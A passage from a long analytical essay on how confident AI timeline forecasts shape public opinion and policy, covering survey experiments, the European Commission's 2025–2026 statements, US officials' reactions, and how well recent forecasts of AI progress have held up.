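People's own estimates of when jobs would disappear barely moved after they read the text. Many of those who read "2026" evidently weren't persuaded, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would want from a government if they were. Menon and Zhang had drawn on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. By that reasoning, a near risk should feel more pressing, but only if people accept that it is near.

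Some participants may have believed the early date without changing their minds about policy. Retraining millions of workers takes years, so someone who expects AI to replace those workers in two years could reasonably conclude that a new scheme would come too late. Others may have wanted the same policies whatever the date. Menon and Zhang didn't test these possibilities, but they connect their result to other research in which making a risk feel closer often fails to increase support for policies against it.

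The study's policy questions were about jobs, not about whether companies should test dangerous models before release or slow down their training. A forecast date might matter more for those safety questions, because a safety law has to be ready before the system it covers.

Menon and Zhang varied the predicted date but not the experts' certainty. Each group read that experts predicted AI by a given year. No group read that experts were sure of 2030, or that they gave it a 30% chance. The results therefore don't show whether "it will happen by 2030" affects people's views more than "it may well happen by 2030".

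### A politician who is sure and one who isn't

An experiment in late 2024 came closer to varying certainty. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's short speech about automation and AI, and others read nothing. The optimistic speech said that these technologies "will lead to a better future", with new jobs and higher productivity. The pessimistic one said they "will lead to a worse future", with fewer jobs and lower wages. A third speech called their impact "uncertain" and listed the good and bad possibilities.

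The table compares each group with the people who read no speech, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as an argument | Gives pro-market arguments | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, certain | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic, certain | +6.7 | +12.1 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Balanced, uncertain | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −3.5 |

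The uncertain speech raised demand for intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic one did. This is some evidence against the fear that nobody will act on an uncertain forecast. The uncertain speech made people less willing to sign a petition, but uncertainty probably isn't the reason, because the optimistic speech expressed no doubt and also made them less willing.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of certainty, because the uncertain politician also described different outcomes from the other two and promised different policies, which would both promote AI and protect workers. A clean test would compare "will lead to a worse future" with the same prediction stated as a probability.

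These effects also appeared under unusually favorable conditions. Participants couldn't continue until they had answered questions about the speech correctly, and few people read political speeches that closely. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, so participants had plenty else to think about, as the public does when it hears about AI timelines.

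### Extinction, jobs and children

Forecasters who give early dates often do so because they fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take power from people, which is a hard message to campaign on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

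Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, find it hard to relate to dangers unlike anything they have lived through, and underestimate exponential growth. They argue that underestimating exponential growth makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Their trial didn't test these explanations.

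The method ranks messages against one another and has no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed people's opinions. A message about jobs can rank above 17 others without changing opinion, which is roughly what Menon and Zhang found with theirs. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people also said they cared deeply about jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility, and they rarely connected the risk to politics.

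Critics of extinction warnings worry that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they sounded alike.

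Headlines about AI's existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. The drop didn't reappear in the third and largest study, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

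Extinction stories can therefore raise concern about extinction without most people finding them compelling. The two studies measured different things. Trippenbach and colleagues' study is more useful to a campaigner choosing a slogan, while a critic who accuses forecasters of distracting the public has to address Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

A single sentence changes opinion less. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others that it "could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. People who read neither averaged 2.50, not reliably different from either group. The gap was widest, 2.70 against 2.22, when the hopeful sentence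 came with pictures of Alexa and Siri and the frightening one with pictures of villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

### A public that is already worried

In October 2025, 48.6% of 2,519 US adults called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same of the risk to the average American, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026). *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that support for further development had already fallen on average in an earlier survey of about 11 Americans a day, which one researcher paid for.

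A pessimistic speech has less room to raise concern about AI when most people are already worried. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 64% of those who read no speech wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 points, equal to nearly one in five of the remaining 36%. It raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, who were only 11% of the sample.

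A confident warning adds little for people who already agree with it confidently, and many of the pessimists were sure of their view before the speeches. Participants had described in their own words how AI was affecting jobs, and a language model sorted the answers by outlook and by how certain they sounded. It rated 54% of the pessimistic answers highly certain, against 40% of the optimistic ones and 21% of the balanced ones. Yet fewer than a quarter of participants knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

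Many people may also now expect advanced AI about as early as the forecasters do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents may have given earlier dates because they had just answered a series of questions on the subject. If the figure is roughly right, though, about half the public already expects an early date. The date that Menon and Zhang's participants seem to have doubted in 2024 might look ordinary now, and their result may not hold in a study run today.

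Worry hasn't made AI a political priority. In the five-country surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When Battiston and colleagues offered petitions on Change.org, about 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. People also seem to worry more for others than for themselves. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. None of the three speeches changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. An early date might matter more by moving AI up people's list of problems than by making them more worried about it, but none of the experiments on dates measured that.

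Poll answers on policy also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, a spread almost three times the largest effect any speech had on demand for intervention. A five-point change in support after a famous forecast could therefore come from the wording, unless pollsters asked the same question before and after.

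### What one message can show

All these experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have seen years of headlines about AI. If confident timelines had already raised concern across the whole country, the control group would be just as worried, and the experiment would find no effect. A null result is therefore compatible with a large earlier effect. The rise in public concern doesn't prove there was one, because job losses, deepfakes and chatbots that harmed children were in the news over the same years.

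Bingaman and colleagues attributed their small effects partly to the treatment, a single brief change of wording, and thought that repeated or longer messages might do more. A book event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of what a longer message can do. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with an unhedged title, and included a talk, a conversation between two sides and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and they became more confident in their estimates.

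People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while no self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, there was no control group, and the second survey came straight after the event. The expert group must also have been small, since the whole sample was 89 people. The study is better evidence that newcomers can be persuaded than that the general public would change its estimate by 20 points.

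People who have a decision to make may also react more strongly than people who only have an opinion. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with 2,000 British and American managers, some of whom watched a video about recent evidence that AI displaces workers. Those who watched it became less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, around three times the smallest effect Menon and Zhang could reliably detect. The video gave no forecast, so the experiment didn't test the effect of dates. But the result suggests that a message about jobs may affect people whose own choices affect those jobs, even though it leaves the public indifferent.

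### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have kept an AI forecast's date the same and varied how certain the speaker sounds. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two related experiments, in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for socially good AI. Agreement among scientists is a reason to feel certain, but it differs from a single speaker's confidence, and the experiments concerned AI's benefits, not its timing. A newer trial by Bottan and Preuss, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, isn't designed to test the effect of a speaker's certainty either. Registered in June 2026 with 1,500 people, it varies whether a video presents technology as replacing workers or helping them, what people learn about who owns capital, and whether the questions mention AI.

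The missing study could use the invented forecaster from the start, whose median for AGI is the end of 2032. Every group would read the same definition of AGI and the same description of the speaker, followed by one of these statements:

| Group | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bare date | "AGI will arrive in 2032." |
| Settled engineering | "We know how to build AGI, and it will arrive in 2032." |
| Verbal hedge | "AGI will perhaps arrive around 2032." |
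| Numeric range | "My central estimate is the end of 2032. There's a 65% chance it arrives between 2028 and 2040, and a 25% chance it comes later or never." |
| Flat denial | "AGI will not arrive before 2050." |
| Denial with a number | "I think there's a 10% chance of AGI before 2050." |
| No forecast | A text of the same length about AI today |

The first four groups would show the effect of certainty when the date stays the same, and the two denials would show whether sceptics gain as much from sounding sure. Because the first two statements claim more than the forecaster believes, the researchers would have to tell participants so at the end.

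Certainty raised persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations in the restaurant experiment by Løhre and colleagues. By the formula above, detecting an effect that size would take about 485 people per group. Policy views probably move less than opinions of a restaurant. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 1,570 people per group, or about 11,000 in all, which is affordable because the study with the three speeches was close to that size. Repeating the first four statements with 2045 in place of 2032 would add another 6,300 people and would show whether certainty matters more when the date is near.

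The most useful measure, which Menon and Zhang's study lacked, would record how likely people think each possible date is. Each participant would spread 100 points over the possible dates, including "never", a week before reading anything and again afterwards. The answers would distinguish people who didn't believe the forecast from people who believed it but didn't care. They would also show who had misunderstood it, such as a participant who reads "2032" and puts 80 points on 2031 to 2033, when the invented forecaster gives those years only a 16% chance.

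To measure views on policy, the researchers should ask about choices that depend on timing, such as whether a safety law should pass this year or wait for more evidence. They should also offer a real petition, because few people who promise to sign one do. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

Researchers can't test an AGI forecast within the life of a research grant, so a follow-up could keep the same wordings but use predictions that come due within weeks, such as whether a new model will pass a particular score on a particular test. The researchers could then measure trust in each speaker before and after the result. If listeners behave as they did with the courtroom witnesses, the speaker who was sure and wrong should lose the most trust.

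## How have policymakers responded to confident forecasts?

Officials can respond to a forecast timeline in more ways than signing a petition, and they leave records of what they said and sometimes why. The best-documented case concerns Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and drafts its budget. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, she said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," according to *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023). She also called for independent scientists with the resources to evaluate AI's risks and the freedom to speak out about them.

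Eighteen months after the Bletchley summit, von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. The table traces her statements up to that point, using the Bletchley text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* and *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025).

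| When | What she said | Who held the view |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "Some say they will exist in 5 years, some say not" | Other people, who disagreed |
| February 2025 | "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" | Other people |
| May 2025 | "Now we expect this to happen already next year" | "We" |

The forecast date barely changed between February and May 2025, but the wording went from "some expect" to "we expect". Listeners in February could infer that other people expected something else, but by May the forecast sounded like the Commission's own finding. Neither version included a probability or a definition of "approach human reasoning".

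She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years ahead, and she complained that 90% of the money was committed from the start. When officials negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Since expectations had changed so much, she argued, nobody could say where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She made the same argument about floods and heatwaves.

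She used a confident forecast to argue that people can foresee very little. That argument depends only on forecasts having changed a great deal, so "some now expect this next year" would have supported it just as well. Dropping the attribution did little for her argument and led to a public dispute.

She gave no source for her 2050 date. If the Commission did plan its 2020 budget around it, officials relied on a late date and left themselves little money they could reallocate when it proved wrong. The date was at least conventional at the time, since even in 2022 the median answer in Katja Grace's survey was that machines would outdo people at every task in 2060.

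### The grounds for "we expect"

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the May forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian news article. The Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and cited Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio.

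Three of the four people on the Commission's list run companies that profit when people expect a lot from AI. The fourth, Bengio, is a Turing Award-winning professor at the University of Montreal who has spent years warning about the technology. The scientists who later protested to von der Leyen named only the three chief executives, and their criticism would have been fairer, and still serious, if they had mentioned him. Nobody on the list was a sceptic about near-term AGI, although Barfield had reported less than two months before the budget speech that many researchers saw the companies' claims as marketing spin.

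The disclosure led to a second complaint because one of its links contained an address associated with ChatGPT. On 14 November 2025 the council accused the Commission of using a chatbot without saying so, in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The link suggests that an official used ChatGPT to look for sources. If that happened after the council's request arrived, the four names show how the Commission defended the forecast, but not necessarily where the speechwriter got it.

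The Commission cited company leaders' statements to support its president's forecast, which is a problem in itself because it regulates those companies. But the documents don't show that the statements led her to include the forecast in her speech, much less that they changed a decision.

### The scientists' letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports. More than 200 academics had signed within days. In the letter, which peberanek quotes at length in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the signatories called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and said the chief executives' claims were driven by profit and ideology. They also argued that such statements made it harder for Commission staff to judge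 what AI companies told them, just as the staff were supposed to start regulating those companies.

Responding to scientists who wanted the European Commission President to withdraw a comment about AI, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

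The first part of the Commission's reply relies on the difference between approaching human reasoning and reaching it. The two do differ, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction. The second part replaces that prediction with a weaker claim that most of the signatories could probably have accepted. If von der Leyen had said in May that progress was outpacing older forecasts, she could have made the same argument for a flexible budget with much better evidence. The Commission adopted the weaker claim without withdrawing the original prediction.

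The budget speech had already dropped the forecast's attribution, and von der Leyen's critics and the press then overstated the level of ability it predicted. MLex's summary describes AI *reaching* human-level reasoning. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs) describes a statement about superintelligence, but neither that word nor "AGI" appears in the speech.

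### Did it change EU policy?

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that speculation about AGI is already shaping EU policy. They cite the AI Continent plan, the European Commission's programme for making Europe a leader in AI, in which the Commission wrote that the next generation of models was "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

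The budget speech can't have shaped the European Commission's plan, because the German text, *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent* (2025), is dated 9 April, nearly six weeks earlier. Both may have drawn on the same industry talk. The sentence gives no date, so it would fit a forecast of AGI in 2027 or in 2047.

The larger difficulty is that the Commission had other reasons to build computing centres. It wanted European start-ups to be able to train models without depending on American companies, and would have wanted that even without any talk of AGI. To show that a forecast mattered, the critics would need something like a draft in which the money or the schedule changed because officials had come to expect AGI sooner, but they offer no such document.

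The listed costs are little evidence that von der Leyen's forecast influenced EU policy. The Commission's own chatbot project, GPT@EC, should cost about 7 million euros over three years, a small sum for the EU. It runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly 200 million euros between 2020 and 2024. Irish data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. Both the cloud payments and that electricity use came before the forecast. The EU's goal of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years is better evidence, though a government could set that goal even if it expected AI to do no more than it does now.

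Shrishak and Birhane's stronger example is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, who said without evidence that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and endorsed Jensen Huang in the same speech. This doesn't show any effect on policy either, but it does show that von der Leyen's speech wasn't just one writer's mistake.

### 2026 arrives

Events have supported von der Leyen's date more than they have supported the letter. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could search huge amounts of code on its own, find previously unknown security flaws and combine them into attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Finding such flaws used to take skilled people a lot of reasoning. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to test, but 2026 was a far better forecast than 2050, and an EU that had kept planning around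 2050 would have been unprepared.

The signatories had called von der Leyen's statement unscientific and inaccurate. Calling it inaccurate now looks like the kind of mistake they accused her of making. Their charge that it was unscientific holds up better, because her grounds for the date are no stronger now that it has turned out well.

Policymakers had better evidence available than statements from the people selling AI models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote in *Beyond the AI hype* that it preferred to rely on established organisations and looked at long-term trends. Officials who want to say that progress is fast can cite measurements of what models do, which anyone can check.

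In September 2026 von der Leyen again cited the chief executives, this time in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. Four days earlier, Amodei had published an essay asking competing laboratories to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve their models more slowly. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she told Parliament the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on models that improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She promised to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it.

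The people developing the technology did not all agree. Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position the day before von der Leyen's speech, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zuckerberg argued that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. Von der Leyen left out his view, much as she had left out the people who "say not" in 2025. She also gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

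Some of her critics also objected to the new message. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness about the risks, but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a plan for what to do if a system can't be shown to stay under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, said the Commission was praising guardrails while working with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

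In 2025 she called European AI essential to the continent's independence and boasted of massive investment in computing. In 2026, when company leaders were forecasting earlier dates than before, she said Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology itself and should help slow it down. This change is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of how forecasts influence policy, in which early dates make governments rush to build. The company leaders may still have influenced her, but if so it was through their recommendations, since their timelines alone could support either policy.

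The Commission can now do more of its own checking. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in a safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures became public because a member of the European Parliament asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Having these staff does not mean that anyone in the safety unit reads the president's speeches before she gives them.

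### Washington hears the same people

The September 2026 warnings also reached the US government but found little favour with Donald Trump, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026). US officials objected that slowing down could hand China an advantage. Two governments heard the same company leaders in the same week and drew opposite conclusions. This suggests that a forecast's effect depends heavily on what officials already want, though the two governments differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of confident forecasts.

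By January 2025, US officials had heard many confident forecasts. On 21 January, the day after taking office, Trump announced the Stargate project, a huge private investment in data centres. *The Myth of AGI* (Bender, 2025) quotes Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was one of the investors, telling the press conference that "AGI is coming very, very soon". Two days later, Trump signed an executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

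Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal his predecessor's AI order, months before Son spoke, so the two-day gap between Son's forecast and Trump's action does not show that the forecast influenced him. Son's forecast gave Trump a grand justification for something he had already decided to do.

Officials in the previous administration also expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, formerly Joe Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that he disliked the term AGI but thought systems that fit it would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the interview. This forecast may not explain why Biden's government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The first restrictions came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and the government justified them by citing weapons and military uses.

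The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, more broadly accuses the people most vocal about existential risks from AGI of having done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm this, since chips, investment and competition with China also sped it up.

US Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior official being reached by a forecast. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause in AI development, he worried that China might not pause too. *AI 2027* was meant to make readers fear a race, but Vance came away thinking about how the US might lose it. Nobody has shown that the scenario changed any of his decisions.

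### Officials who were sure it wasn't coming

Government officials have also confidently dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Within days David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted a rapid take-off in which one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the best models now had similar capabilities. In the following weeks Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong.

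Sacks had some evidence, since the leading models scored about the same on many tests. Those scores counted against the idea that one company was already pulling away, but they were weak evidence about when any company would reach AGI, because several could reach it at about the same time. Krishnan's conclusion doesn't follow. One underwhelming model in 2025 could make AGI in 2027 or 2028 somewhat less likely, but it couldn't prove anything about those years.

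The dismissal mattered to several open questions, including whether to sell advanced chips to China. A government that expects AGI soon has more reason to withhold the chips, while one that expects AI to be an ordinary industry for a long time has more reason to sell them and win customers. Again, the record does not show that the forecast came before the policy. Nvidia announced in July 2025, before GPT-5 was released, that Washington would let it resume selling its H20 chip in China. Sacks's post is better evidence of how the administration defended its approach than of how it chose that approach.

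These statements were worse by the standard applied to von der Leyen. Her forecast was poorly sourced and vague about the level of ability it predicted, but she used it to argue for keeping options open. Krishnan treated an open question as settled, and a reader who trusted him would have seen no reason to prepare.

Hürriyet Daily News reports that less than a year later, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. Officials were responding to what Mythos could already do, not to a forecast, and they moved from concern to a binding order much faster than they had responded to any of the predictions. This was the strongest government action in any of these cases, but also the one officials had the least time to think about. Waiting for a demonstration before acting only works if the first demonstration isn't itself a disaster.

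### What officials know, and what gets their attention

Cases like these can't show what an official would have done without the forecast. Surveys and experiments can come closer to showing this, but none has tested how AGI timelines affect people in government.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 in spring 2023, after it. Across both groups, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

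Officials in that position resemble the participants in the photograph experiments who couldn't check their adviser and followed the confident one. A county official can't test whether "two to three years" is right and usually has no staff who can. This is only an analogy, because Hatz and colleagues didn't ask the officials whom they believed. Ministers and presidents have far more help, but a confident forecast still made it into the budget speech.

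The survey is more informative about what changes officials' minds. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year. It rose 25 points among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and nine points among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% a year later, while the share who expected it to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. These shifts are large compared with the 6.7-point increase in the public's demand for intervention that a politician's pessimistic speech produced.

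Hatz and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT caused the change between the two surveys, but they can't rule out other events. Forecasts may have contributed, because AI researchers and company leaders also issued many warnings in the months after ChatGPT's release. But officials could also use ChatGPT themselves, and if that experience influenced them more than the warnings did, the result would fit the Mythos case.

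Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Each email told a story, offered expert information, or only described the organisation. Stories drew about as much engagement from legislators as expert information, and both drew more than the plain description.

If that holds for timelines, a month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* could interest a legislator as much as a table of probabilities would. But opening an email or following a link is a small step that, like Vance's reading, shows only attention. The experiment does not show what the legislators believed afterwards or how they voted.

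### How officials handle a range

A legislator who reads a forecast may make little use of the uncertainty in it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, gave policymakers, development workers and researchers the results of studies on aid programmes and recorded how their estimates changed. Many took part at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants paid too little attention to how precise a result was, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

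An invented case shows how much precision should matter. Suppose an official's best guess for AGI is 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years, and leave "never" aside to keep the sums simple. A forecaster then tells the official 2030. The share of the distance that the official should move towards 2030 is

s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the official's own guess and e the spread of the forecaster's. If the forecaster's spread is two years, the share is 100 ÷ 104, or 96%, and the official should now expect AGI in about 2031. If it is 20 years, the share is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, and the official should move only to 2042. Someone who ignores the spread will move about the same distance in both cases.

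Overstating certainty should most mislead listeners who handle precision correctly, because they will trust a falsely narrow range. Officials who neglect the spread would be misled about equally by a bare "2030" and by an honest "2030, give or take 20 years", because they respond mainly to the central date. A careful forecaster's range would therefore protect them less than the experiments on trust might suggest. Vivalt and Coville studied cash transfers and school meals, not dates, so applying their findings to AI forecasts remains a guess.

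The tendency to give good news more weight than bad is harder to apply to officials, because they disagree about what good news would be. An economics minister who wants growth may welcome a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon, while someone who has to write a safety law will be relieved by a later date. Forecasters disagree enough that both could find and believe a forecast they like.

Intelligence agencies have long preferred phrases such as "likely" to numerical probabilities, partly for fear that numbers would make analysts' guesses look scientific and embolden the people reading them. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals scenarios that called for a decision on a risky action, with the chances stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action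 and more open to gathering further information first.

That is encouraging for a forecaster who wants to tell a minister "30% by the end of 2029" but fears the minister will hear a certainty. It isn't clear from this which AI policy would benefit. The scenarios had an obviously risky option, but officials may disagree about which AI policy is the gamble. One thinks it is letting companies train more powerful models, and another thinks it is holding them back while China continues. Numbers might make the first more hesitant to allow training and the second more hesitant to restrict it. The appetite for more information does carry over to AI, because either official could ask for tests of current models before deciding.

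However, the same study found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those whose judgment was poorest. Ministers may therefore benefit somewhat from hearing an adviser's percentage, but may become more confident if an interviewer presses them to name one themselves.

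## How accurate have confident forecasts been, and what does a miss cost?

In 2025 Sriram Krishnan was sure that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI, while several company leaders were equally sure that it was coming soon. Enough forecast dates have now passed to show how accurate each side has been. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, much of it about AI safety. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, usually those in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year.

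Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and not by much. He judged that someone who heard them promise something within six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

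| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
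| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical member missed the first two by more than he did. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030.

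The METR record nearly reached the panel's median year-end forecasts before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

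Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that test scores tend to multiply. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a few months. Someone who expects another two points in every such period will predict 10% after four periods, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. (The doubling has to slow before 100%, so this works only for the lower part of the curve.)

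### The mathematics forecasts

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review concerns famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve one, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians could take several years to formally validate the result. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. If the Navier–Stokes result holds, his Brier score for that forecast would be 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

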